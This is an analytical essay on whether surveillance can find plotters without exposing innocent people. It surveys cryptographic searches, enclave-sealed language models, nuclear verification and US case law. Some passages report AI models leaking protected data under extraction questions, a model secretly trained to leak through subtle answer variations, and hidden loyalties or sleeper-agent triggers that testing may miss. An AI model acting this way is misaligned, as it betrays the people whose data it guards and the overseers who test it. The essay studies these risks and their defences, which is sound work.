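If all the agencies collude, they can decrypt everything, and Segal and colleagues accept that the public would then be no better off than it is now. They suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government, but this helps only in a country where one person doesn't control all three. They also assume that the agencies follow the steps correctly even if they are curious about the data, so the protocol doesn't guarantee protection against the agent with the fake lists.

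In his 2014 talk, summarised in USENIX's *Conference Reports* (2014), Segal also wanted a limit on how long a search could stay secret. The protocol helps with this only by giving every agency the final result. Any of them could then tell the people concerned, but the protocol doesn't require it.

A harder problem is that the protocol works equally well wherever the masts are. If the lists came from masts near three opposition rallies, the same steps would identify the phones of everyone who went to all three, many of whom would probably be organisers. A limit on the number of matches wouldn't prevent this, because the result would be short. The search also wouldn't expose people who went to only one rally, which might make it easier to defend in public. The only real obstacle would be an agency that refused to take part.

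### Following a suspect's calls

Three crime scenes are an unusually convenient starting point. Often the police have only a suspect and want to know who is working with him, so they look at whom he phoned, whom those people phoned, and so on. This is called contact chaining, and the number of people it reaches grows very fast. If each person has 30 contacts, a search three calls deep reaches 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant.

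Segal and colleagues designed a version in which the phone companies look up the contacts and give the agencies only encrypted numbers. The warrant has to specify the suspect's number, how many calls away from it to search, and how many contacts a phone can have before the search stops following its calls. Without that cap, a suspect's call to a pizzeria would lead the police to everyone else who had recently phoned it. The agencies can then compare the encrypted contacts with another list, such as a tower dump, and decrypt only the numbers that appear on both.

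They tested it on an anonymised Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, whom they divided among four imaginary phone companies. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted contacts took about 110 seconds. The companies can still read their own call records and learn which of their customers the search touched, so the method protects customers from the state but not from the phone company. Knowing which customers were touched also lets the companies notice if the agencies search too widely.

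### Finding tax fraud in hidden invoices

With private set intersection, investigators can learn only which entries several lists share. *Secure multiparty computation* is more general. It lets several parties calculate something together from data that none of them can read. The Estonian tax authorities considered using it to catch companies that cheat on value-added tax, as Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues (2015) describe in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*.

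The tax board estimated that Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year to this kind of fraud. The government proposed that companies report their transactions with every partner they did more than €1,000 of business with in a month, so that the board could compare what sellers declared with what buyers claimed. Companies objected to the paperwork and to the risk that a tax officer might copy the data and take it to a private-sector job. The president vetoed the law, partly because it would create "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

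Bogdanov and his colleagues, most of them at the Estonian company Cybernetica, thought the board could do the comparison without having the database. They built a prototype on Cybernetica's Sharemind software, which splits each figure into three meaningless pieces and sends each piece to a different server. Suppose a company has invoices for €100 and €50. The software might split the 100 into 37, 81 and −18, and the 50 into −60, 15 and 95. Each server adds its two pieces, giving −23, 96 and 77. These add up to 150, so the servers have found the total without any of them seeing an invoice. Real systems choose the pieces so that one alone reveals nothing. Addition is easy, but to multiply or compare hidden numbers the servers have to send messages back and forth, and the network seemed to be the prototype's bottleneck.

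The proposal was for the tax board to run one server, the Estonian Traders Association another, and a registry centre under the Ministry of Justice the third. This divides power better than giving all three to government agencies, because the companies' own association could refuse to run a search it had not agreed to.

The prototype made three checks. It looked for buyers who reported buying more from a partner than the partner reported selling them. It looked for companies whose listed invoices made up too small a share of their declared sales. Then it marked the partners of risky companies as possibly risky. The board would see only the risk scores, and would ask for detailed records only where a score was high.

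Bogdanov and colleagues tested the prototype on artificial data and estimated that it could process a month of Estonian transactions, about 50 million, in ten days on €20,000 of hardware. The board was used to processing its returns in three days. The researchers thought they could make the system ten times faster, and the board didn't much mind the hardware cost.

The board never deployed the prototype. The president let a revised law through, and the board went on building an ordinary, unencrypted system. Its officials agreed that the prototype protected companies better than existing technology could. But the board's risk analysts were used to keeping their methods secret. All three organisations running the servers would have had to know what the servers were calculating, so the board would in effect have had to tell the traders how it chose whom to investigate. Its director general liked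 the idea of more openness, but said the board would have to change its processes significantly first.

So the prototype largely removed the trade-off between privacy and security, but it still faced the one Garfinkel described between accountability and security. Other agencies might not react as this tax office did, but an intelligence service is unlikely to be more willing to share its methods.

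The technology was good enough for real use. In 2015 Estonian statisticians used Sharemind to link ten million tax records with half a million education records, to see whether students with jobs were failing to graduate on time. But that was a single study, and nobody was trying to evade it.

### Homomorphic encryption

Secure multiparty computation needs several organisations that won't collude. *Homomorphic encryption* can work with a single computer, which calculates on encrypted data and produces an encrypted answer that it can't read.

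The toy cipher can do some of this. With the key 3, the number 2 becomes 8 and the number 5 becomes 10. A computer that sees only the 8 and the 10 can multiply them to get 80, which leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 23. Encrypting 10, the product of 2 and 5, with the same key also gives 11, so the computer has multiplied 2 by 5 without seeing either number. Fully homomorphic schemes can add as well as multiply, and programmers can build any calculation from those two operations.

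Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that homomorphic encryption needed heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multiparty computation needed less computation but more messages between the parties. Their comparison is six years old and gives no prices, so it is a poor guide to the cost of searching a country's messages in 2026. Somebody also has to hold the key that decrypts the answer. If that key also decrypts the data, and the state has both the key and the encrypted data, the encryption does not protect anyone from the state.

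### Searching a social network without exposing the innocent

Even a search that hides every list can expose an innocent person once the police act on the result. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has discussed it with her small-town doctor and with her uncle, who is a specialist. If the police arrest both men for health insurance fraud involving that disease, the neighbours may guess that she is the link between them.

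Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, developed a way to search a network of contacts for targets, such as terrorists, while limiting what the result can reveal about everyone else's contacts. They adapted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, so that it protects only people who are not targets. Take two networks, *G* and *G′*, which have the same targets and differ only in the contacts of one innocent person. For a search *A* and any set of possible results *S*, the guarantee is

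Pr[*A*(*G*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*G′*) ∈ *S*].

Kearns and his colleagues call e^ε the risk multiplier. The patient might face a 10 per cent chance of some harmful result if she knew nobody. With a multiplier of 1.17, her actual contacts can raise that chance to 11.7 per cent at most. A multiplier of 1 would mean that her contacts made no difference.

Investigators start with one known target and look into his contacts, beginning with those most closely linked to the targets found so far. Whenever they find another target, they look into that person's contacts too. They continue until every remaining contact turns out to be innocent. This part of the search needs no randomness because it always finds everyone in the connected group of targets, whoever innocent people's contacts are, so the list of names reveals nothing about those contacts.

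The danger comes when investigators look for a separate group, because an innocent person like the patient may be the only link to it. The program scores everyone not yet investigated on closeness to the known targets, for example by counting shared contacts. It then adds a random number to each score, and investigators check people from the highest score down until they find a new target. Since chance might have put that target near the top, an arrest no longer shows that a particular person connected the two groups. Each additional group weakens the protection, and a search that finds *k* groups has a risk multiplier of e^((*k*−1)ε).

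Kearns and colleagues tested how much the randomness hurt the search on two real networks, one linking 235,710 film actors who had appeared together and the other linking 956,043 scientists who had written papers together. They created artificial targets using a random process that spread through each network. When most targets belonged to one big group, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search did with the same number of investigations, and the risk multiplier was about 1.17. The private search fell further behind when there were several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches did badly, and the private one did slightly worse. The multiplier stayed below 2 in every test, but with these settings it would pass 2 at the fifteenth group.

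We would expect careful plotters to form small, separate groups, so the case where both searches did badly may be the most relevant. It's also a little unclear how much we can learn about terrorists from artificial targets among film actors, since terrorists have reasons to avoid contacting each other.

The guarantee offers output privacy, which limits what outsiders can learn about people from the results of the search. It offers no input privacy and hardly protects people from the agency running the search, which has everybody's contacts from the start. Investigators also look into many innocent people along the way, and Kearns and his colleagues acknowledge that this is an intrusion even if nobody ever finds out. Adding more randomness protects people's contacts better but sends investigators after more innocent people. The investigations also have to be secret, since interviewing somebody's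 friends would reveal that the search had reached him.

### Somebody has to know what to look for

Kearns and his colleagues also assume that an investigation always correctly determines whether somebody is a target. That may be reasonable for an infection with a good test, but it's much less reasonable for a plot, where a few people may have talked about an attack without deciding anything.

The FBI could ask a precise question because the robberies had already happened, and the tax board could because a buyer and a seller should both report the same sale. An agency trying to prevent an attack has no crime scene to start from, so it would have to guess what to search for. It could ask for phones that had been near a chemical supplier, a storage unit and a government building, but it would mostly find delivery drivers. It would also miss plotters who had read about the method, because they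 would leave their phones at home.

Some plots might have a recognisable signature. If a group split an order for a dangerous DNA sequence among several suppliers, each part might look harmless, but the suppliers could compare encrypted orders to see whether the parts fitted together. Biologists would have to specify the dangerous sequences beforehand, which they could probably do for some known pathogens. It is hard to think of a similar signature for a coup. The leaders Davidson and colleagues worry about would talk to generals and AI executives as part of their normal work, and might not yet intend to seize power.

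In principle, secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption can run any program, including an AI model that reads messages and judges whether they look like a plot. But an agency that had to approve a large language model would have no rules to read and couldn't predict whom the model would flag, whereas the Estonian traders could have read the rules for the three tax checks and objected to them.

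## Can an AI model read everything and report only a verdict?

Suppose one bank has flagged a shell company that routes funds and a customer who keeps depositing slightly less than $10,000. Another bank has flagged a front business that passes transfers straight through and an account that splits its deposits to stay below a threshold. Private set intersection would find nothing, because no account is on both lists, but anyone who read the lists would see that the banks have the same two problems. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use this example to explain that a language model, unlike private set intersection, can compare entries by their meaning.

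The same ability would let a model try to answer a question like "Is this group preparing an attack?" The methods in the previous section can't do this, because no programmer can write that question as a list match, or even as a complete set of rules. A model can consider whether a threat was a joke, or whether "the party on Friday" is a party or code for something else, though it may get the answer wrong.

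Running a model on encrypted messages is possible but still extremely slow. Duddu and He cite a system that took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model. At that speed, a 60-word report would take at least five hours. So designers mostly let the model read unencrypted text inside a sealed machine and try to control what comes out.

### Drexler's architecture

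The engineer Eric Drexler sketches a system of this kind in his essay *Security without Dystopia*. He wants it to find plans for hijackings, bombs or biological attacks while reliably ruling out mass surveillance.

AI systems would work inside a security boundary, with access to raw data from many sources, and could follow any clue. They might connect a rented lorry, a large order of chemicals and a conversation about a crowded building. Only information identifying the threat would leave the boundary, possibly without names at first. Human investigators could then ask questions about that case. The system would limit the number and scope of their questions, so investigators might learn whether the chemicals had arrived but couldn't browse the suspects' medical records. If the answers provided substantial evidence of a serious threat, investigators would gain access to more of the data, which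 Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena. Decision-makers would then receive the information they needed to act.

If an AI model reported only a verdict, nobody would have to read innocent people's messages to find a suspect. A limit on the number of questions would also stop an investigator from looking up the whole population one person at a time.

Drexler acknowledges that the software would be complex, that large systems have more ways to fail, and that people would need reasons to trust this one. He also leaves open who decides what counts as substantial evidence. Unlike the bank-robbery search, his system needs a place where a machine can read everybody's data. If the boundary failed, an intruder would get far more than 150,000 phone numbers.

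### Secure enclaves and attestation

The usual way to build such a boundary is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data meant to be unreadable to the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Enclaves now work with the graphics processors that run language models. In benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, sealing the model this way slows it by less than 7 per cent.

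But a sealed machine also prevents outsiders from seeing what it is running. *Remote attestation* deals with this. An outsider sends the enclave a new random number, called a nonce. The enclave computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. It then signs the fingerprint and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects:

attestation = Sign(secret key; Hash(code), nonce).

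According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the outsider then checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches a version the outsider trusts, and that the nonce is the one just sent. Without the nonce, a dishonest owner could run the approved code once, save the attestation and keep showing it after changing the code.

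The same method works for a language model. Duddu and He's system takes one fingerprint of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and another that covers the instructions, input and output. A court that had approved one model and one question could then check that an agency had used both. This is close to what Garfinkel hoped for, which was proof that a search had not been changed.

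However, attestation proves only which code is running, and the code may be bad. A model's fingerprint shows the court that nobody has swapped the model for another one, but not whom it will flag. The court also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could vouch for an enclave that doesn't exist.

### Trusting a model instead of a proof

Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without telling each other how much they have. They could each tell a friend they both trust. Cryptographers invented secure multiparty computation for people who have no such friend. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model in place of the friend. The model would receive both figures and could answer only "first" or "second".

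They set three conditions for trusting the model:

- It must be *stateless*, which means that it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- The system must have fixed rules for what information goes in and comes out, and the people involved must be able to verify those rules, the model and its instructions.
- The model must be capable of the task, and its behaviour must match what everyone involved expects.

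Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a chip that contains one model and nothing else. Inspectors X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. The model can respond only with a number from 1 to 10. These limits leave it almost no way to pass on any private data it reads. They admit that real systems so far meet all three conditions only partly.

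In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' passwords safely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and a question. The model reads the code and can answer only "YES" or "NO". In another example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property. Cameras record the premises, and at the end of the day a model reviews the recordings and reports only severe damage. The landlord learns very little, but the tenant has to work in front of cameras all day and hope that nobody changes the question the model is asked.

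A related proposal for selling inventions would make the output all or nothing. An inventor can't easily sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) suggests having AI agents negotiate for both sides inside an enclave. In the version that *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) uses for its tests, the enclave releases the invention and the agreed terms if there is a deal, and erases the conversation if there isn't. A search for plots could likewise erase everything it had worked out about people it didn't flag.

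A model gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic protocol. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol gives the right answer and reveals nothing else, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard or certain parties don't collude. Shumailov and colleagues describe their own guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker". They think some of this is unavoidable, because a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer and ordinary language often doesn't supply one. "Preparing an attack", for example, has no exact definition.

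They also tested a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a task that does have exact answers. Given a network of coloured points, it had to say whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right on only 35 per cent of a thousand networks. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct (83 per cent), but it recognised only 14 per cent of the valid ones. This was a small model that Google has long since replaced. The instructions may also have confused it, since they numbered the colours 1 to 3 but included a 0 in the example. The model was better at writing a program to check the colours than at checking them itself. That suggests leaving anything with an exact answer to ordinary software, which outsiders can read, and using the model only for the rest.

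### What the first working systems can do

Two research groups published working systems in 2026. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that logs in to a person's bank, shop or hospital account from inside an enclave. A model reads the records, and the system issues a signed claim about them. For example, a reviewer could prove that she knows a lot about espresso machines without showing anyone what she has bought. Without publishing its code, a company could get a certificate that the code deletes customers' card numbers.

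Duddu and He tested how much a model in an enclave reveals through its answers. They gave models documents containing names, places, dates and contact details that the models were supposed to protect, then asked questions designed to extract them. Three small open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, revealed protected details in 59 to 100 per cent of their answers. Sealing the machine is therefore not enough if the person asking the questions can use them to extract what the model was supposed to protect.

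They trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked information. Together, these defences reduced the leaks to between 1 and 3 per cent, and the average did not exceed 5 per cent in any of their main tests. The answers on this task were nearly as accurate as before, but on another task, finding what several collections of texts had in common, one model's accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

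The true leakage may have been higher. The researchers counted only details that a standard program had identified as sensitive, so they call their figures a lower bound. They also used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge afterwards whether anything had leaked. If it tends to miss certain hints, it would have missed them both times. Even 3 per cent is a lot if an operator can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 95 per cent.

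Scale is another problem. Duddu and He's system hides which records matter to a question by reading every record in the database each time, which they consider prohibitive above 100,000 records. A search for unknown plotters would have to read every record anyway, but it would cover far more than 100,000. Their fastest model took 1.9 seconds per record. At that rate, one graphics processor would need about three years to read the 50 million transactions that Estonian companies make in a month. A rich state could buy thousands of processors, so cost is unlikely to protect people for long.

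### The box that both sides have to trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a simpler version of this problem since the 1990s. Countries that agree to dismantle warheads may want proof that the object in a container is a warhead. Detectors can measure the radiation it gives off, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurements, compares them with an agreed standard and shows only whether the object passed, for example with a green or red light.

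In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway started to develop a device that checks whether the proportion of one type of plutonium is above a threshold, without displaying the figure. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and further tests in 2014. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but its developers were still working out how to interpret the result for an unknown object in a real inspection.

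Both sides have to trust the box. The country that owns the warhead fears that it might record secrets, and the inspectors fear that the owner has tampered with it so that it always shows green. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, their hosts would not explain how the containers were built and told them little about the building. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts could fool the detector, so they never settled on a suitable way to inspect.

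That box does one simple calculation, and its developers built it from ordinary electronic parts so that both countries could understand it. A language model is far more complicated. The two countries could also refuse the inspection if they didn't trust the box. In a search of a whole population, the people with secrets to protect are the citizens, and they can't each examine the AI system or refuse the search. Somebody would have to examine it for them, and that person would need access that intelligence agencies rarely like to give.

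In a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a way to verify warheads without hiding any measurements in a box. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and both buckets in a pair contain the same large, random number of marbles. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he never knew how many marbles those buckets held at the start. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, Bob would miss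 it only if he left that pair until last, a chance of one in ten.

For warheads, detectors replace the buckets and neutrons replace the marbles. Suppose a detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0. The owner secretly picks a random starting number, say 5, and sets two detectors to it. A genuine reference warhead adds 4 to the first detector, which then shows 1. If the warhead under inspection is identical, it adds 4 to the second detector, which also shows 1. The inspector sees that the numbers match but learns nothing about the design, because the starting number was random. In the researchers' computer simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

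Their later version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), is also designed never to measure the sensitive information. The owner preloads the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead, and the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on which object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. This work also relied on calculations, but Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later compared objects this way.

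The 2014 paper suggests that similar methods could compare personal data without measuring it. This might work for anything with a known signature, but an unfamiliar conversation has none. Something has to read the conversation to judge whether it is dangerous, so a search for new plots still needs the box.

### How much a yes or no can reveal

A green light conveys only one bit of information, but an operator who can choose the questions can learn a lot from a series of such answers. Suppose a model has read everyone's messages, and its operator wants to know which of 1,048,576 people wrote an anonymous pamphlet. He numbers the people and asks whether the author is in the first half of the list. Either answer leaves 524,288 people. He splits those in half and asks again. After 20 questions one person is left, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Thirteen more questions would be enough to pick out one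 person from everyone on Earth.

None of those answers reveals anything private by itself. A rule against asking about pamphlets protects the author. The system therefore has to fix its questions in advance, and attestation can help by proving which question the model received. Limiting the number of questions also helps, but this search needs only 20, so a limit high enough for useful police work could still allow it.

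The operator must not be free to choose the data either, a problem that also arose with the agent's fake lists in the bank search. Even if the only approved question is "Do these messages show preparation for an attack?", he could submit the messages of one rival after another until the model wrongly flags one of them, then use that result against the rival.

A useful search also has to reveal a minimum amount of information. "Yes, somebody in this city is planning an attack" would cause panic and help nobody. To point to one person among 1,048,576, the system has to release 20 bits, and Drexler's "threat-identifiers" have to carry at least that much for the police to find anyone. If the system gives a verdict on every person, it produces over a million verdicts. For innocent people, the subject of the question matters much more than the length of the answer. One "yes" to a question about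 someone's religion or politics may be enough to ruin their life, while the operator learns almost nothing about them from a reliable "no" to a question about bombs.

### Where the design could fail

The model may be wrong. It could mistake a film script for a plan, and investigators who saw only the verdict would have no way to notice. The best response is to use the verdict only to open an inquiry, and to let investigators ask for the passages that caused the alarm, as Drexler's limited questions would allow. This reduces the harm from false alarms, but a person would then read some innocent people's messages. How many depends on the model's error rate and on how rare plotters are. This approach does not help with missed plots, because investigators would not follow up on a negative verdict.

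People may also try to mislead the model. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with real Amazon purchase records. A person who wanted to look like an expert had to make real purchases, but a modest budget was enough to shift the model's score noticeably. The enclave could prove that the records came from Amazon, but not that the purchases were sincere. Plotters could likewise try to make their messages look harmless, or an enemy could send incriminating ones to an innocent person.

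The best defence is probably to rely on several independent sources, because it's harder to fake consistent bank, telephone and delivery records than a few messages. Developers can also train a model on attempts to deceive it. Duddu and He trained theirs to resist leaking secrets, though, which is a different skill from judging deceptive text. Keeping the model secret would make it harder for plotters to practise on a copy. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in an enclave more or less requires an open model, because outsiders can't approve a model they can't examine. Enclaves therefore don't remove Garfinkel's trade-off between accountability and security.

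A hidden bias or secret loyalty would be worse than an honest mistake. A model might flag one ethnic group too readily, or ignore any plot that involved the president's allies. Breckenridge and colleagues also studied a model that somebody has secretly trained to leak private facts through small variations in normal-looking answers. They found that strictly limiting the form of the answers greatly reduced how much it could leak. But the same limits would make a secret loyalty harder to detect, because a "no" that protects the president's friends looks like any other "no".

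Testers can invent plots, give them to the model, and change only the plotters' names and affiliations to see whether the verdict changes. Attestation makes such tests more valuable because it proves that the model in use is the one they tested. They could also run the same cases through another developer's model and investigate any disagreements. These tests should catch an ordinary bias, but they are less likely to catch something like the "sleeper agents" that Davidson and colleagues discuss, because the testers would have to guess what triggers them.

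Finally, security researchers have repeatedly found hardware flaws in enclaves, some serious enough to expose the data inside or to make a false attestation look genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues reply that the machines should be in a reputable company's data centre, where attackers can't physically reach them, and that outsiders should reject attestations from machines with outdated protection. This is reasonable for uses such as proving that someone knows about espresso. But an intelligence agency that kept the machine in its own building would have physical access to it, so the reply works only if somebody independent of the agency houses the machine.

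## Is privacy lost when only a machine reads?

A sealed system that worked perfectly would read everybody's messages, but its staff would see almost none of them. Long before language models existed, people argued about whether that takes away anyone's privacy. The best-known argument that it doesn't comes from Richard Posner, who made it while he was a federal appeals judge.

### Posner's argument

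In late 2005 Americans learned that the National Security Agency had been monitoring citizens inside the United States without following the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Posner (2005) defended the monitoring in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that there was too much data for officers to read, so computers first searched it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter. He argued that this search can't invade anyone's privacy because a computer isn't sentient, and that it even protects privacy by keeping most of the data away from intelligence officers.

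Officers would still read whatever the computers picked out. The only valid reason Posner saw to forbid this was the fear that officials might use the information to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought that danger was more remote than ever, because partisan rivalry and a competitive press had made the American government "a sieve". He also wanted to search widely, since even a terrorist's unwitting neighbours might have useful information. A critic at TeachPrivacy objected that this meant watching people even if nobody suspected them of anything.

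Posner is right that it matters whether a person or a machine reads. A spam filter scans every email, and hardly anyone is embarrassed by that. But his point about sentience applies only to the initial sifting by machine. After that, he relies on leaks to keep officials honest, and leaks can be slow. The NSA's PRISM programme began in 2007 and stayed secret until 2013. If AI also replaces the analysts, fewer people will be able to leak anything. Davidson and colleagues worry about coups with few human accomplices for the same reason.

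Posner later went much further. According to The Intercept (2014), he told a conference that year that the agency should have "carte blanche" to collect what it wanted, because privacy should have very little weight against national security. This is a separate argument from the claim that machines don't invade privacy, since someone can accept that claim and still think it matters a great deal when people do.

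Posner's argument was also easier to accept in 2005, when people still had to do most of the understanding, than it is now. Schneier's *AI and Spying* distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which finds out what they say. Surveillance became cheap years ago, but spying still needed human listeners. AI can now summarise millions of conversations, or identify someone's confidants from the secrets they share.

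### When data count as "collected"

American military intelligence once defined "collected" data in a way that fitted Posner's view well. Under the 1982 rules, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook quoted by The Intercept (2014), an employee had to receive the information for official use and do something that showed an intention to use or keep it. Electronic data counted only after somebody had processed them into "intelligible form", a phrase the handbook describes as somewhat problematic. People often summarise these rules slightly inaccurately, saying that data counted as collected only once a human analyst had read them. Analysts could hold information for up to six months while a supervisor decided whether they were allowed to collect it.

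So an agency could store many intercepted messages and still deny, by its own definition, that it had collected them. It is unclear how this definition would apply to a language model, because a model's summary of a telephone call is intelligible, but an employee might never receive it.

In 2016 the Defense Department changed the rule on when information counts as collected. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, it now counts as collected when a defence intelligence organisation receives it, and the protections begin then. The department could make this change without settling whether a machine can invade privacy, because it only had to accept that safeguards may start too late if they wait until somebody reads the data.

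### Which objections survive a sealed machine?

The simplest reply to Posner is that people can read the data later. A message that only software has seen today may still be in storage when a less scrupulous government takes office. This is a strong objection to most real systems. It is much weaker against a sealed machine that erases what it reads, though the seal could fail and investigators would still read some messages after false alarms. The best protection is to have no central store. In July 2025 Google moved its Location History records from its own servers to users' devices. Justice Elena Kagan notes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that Google says it can no longer answer police requests for everyone who was near a crime scene.

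Another reply is that a machine's verdict has consequences. If software marks a man as a likely bomber, the police may question him, search his house or stop him from flying. The effect on him is the same whether or not the software has feelings. Sealing the machine doesn't weaken this objection, because the system is meant to lead to action against the people it flags. But the objection applies only to those people, since someone whose messages the machine reads and clears without keeping a record suffers no such consequence. The objection therefore supports accurate models and a right to challenge a verdict, rather than a ban on machine reading.

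The remaining reply comes from republican theorists of freedom (the tradition in political thought, not the American party), such as Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. They hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has reason to keep him happy. In the same way, citizens whose government could look through their messages whenever it liked would be less free even if it never looked.

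On the republican view, what matters about a power is whether the people subject to it have some control over it. The police in every state can break down any door, but an officer who needs a warrant can't do so at will. So a seal helps only if it binds the operator. Schneier says the same software could find everyone who is plotting a crime or everyone who plans to attend a political protest. If officials can switch from the first search to the second, the public depends on their goodwill.

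If the rules can't be changed secretly, people at least know what the machine is looking for, which removes the worst version of the problem. But a president who could change what it looks for by announcing the change on television would still have power over everyone. To meet the republican objection fully, someone independent must be able to refuse the change, and the public needs a realistic way to shut the system down. This is the only one of the three objections that sealing can answer for everyone, flagged or not, but doing so takes institutions as well as cryptography.

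### Searches that reveal only contraband

American judges have accepted something close to Posner's argument in cases about sniffer dogs. The Fourth Amendment restricts "searches", so the police have much more freedom if what they do isn't a search.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that having a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage at an airport wasn't a search, because the dog doesn't expose lawful things that would otherwise stay hidden. The police lost the case anyway, because they had kept the luggage for 90 minutes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Court applied similar reasoning to a chemical test on white powder from a damaged parcel. The test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and the justices saw no legitimate privacy interest in hiding that.

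In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the idea to cars. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while he wrote a warning ticket, a colleague walked a dog round the car. The dog alerted at the boot. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a sniff during a lawful stop is allowed if it reveals only a substance that nobody has a right to possess. But the police can't keep a driver waiting for the dog, because the Court also said that a stop for a warning ticket can become unlawful if it lasts longer than the ticket reasonably requires.

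Like Garfinkel's example of the bag, FindLaw's commentary contrasts a physical search with a dog's sniff. Police who ransack a home for drugs also learn what the owner reads and how tidy he is, but a sniff reveals none of this. Justice David Souter dissented in *Illinois v. Caballes*. According to Legal Dictionary's article on the case, he argued that drug dogs often alert to things that turn out not to be drugs, and that this can unjustly invade someone's privacy.

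Two other rulings limit the idea. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that agents conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from marijuana-growing lamps, even though the imager showed nothing intimate. The justices in *Caballes* saw no conflict with that ruling because a thermal imager, unlike a drug dog, can also detect lawful activity. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held that taking a drug dog onto a suspect's front porch was a search, although the dog could detect only contraband. The majority reasoned mainly from property law. Custom allows visitors to walk up and knock, but not to bring a police dog to look for evidence. Justice Kagan wrote in a concurrence that privacy led to the same result.

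### Would the rulings cover a model that reads messages?

A government lawyer would say that a sealed model is better than a drug-sniffing dog, and that innocent people have nothing to complain about because the model reports only plots.

The comparison with the drug dog in *Caballes* fails in an important way, because the dog detects drugs that nobody may lawfully possess, while a model that flags a plot is interpreting what people have said. People may lawfully write novels about bombs, buy fertiliser and say that they would love to see a minister dead, so some of the speech the model flags will be lawful. *Caballes* would fit much better if the software could recognise only exact copies of files that are illegal to own, such as known images of child abuse. The model also has to read everything it checks, while a dog sniffs only the air around a bag.

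*Chatrie* makes the government's case harder. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres over one hour. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Writing for the majority, Kagan rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements was too little to count. She wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the quality or quantity of the information, and that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". She also compared location records to emails and photographs, which people reasonably see as their own even when a company stores them.

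So a government can't defend a scan just because it found nothing on most people. It could still argue that *Caballes* depends on what a method can reveal, not what it happens to find. It could also point out that in *Chatrie* the police received the data. If a sealed machine had compared the records and released one name, the police would never have had the other 18 users' movements. *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether that difference matters. But the majority worried that access to everyone's records gives the government a "virtual panopticon", and forcing companies to feed all their customers' messages into a government machine would raise the same worry. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, would ask whether the government had searched a person's "papers" or "effects", and emails closely resemble papers whether a person or a machine reads them.

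If the scan is a search, the police would normally need a warrant to run it, and it is hard to see how they could show probable cause for a whole population. The warrant requirement has exceptions for emergencies, so a credible warning of an attack within hours might justify a narrower scan.

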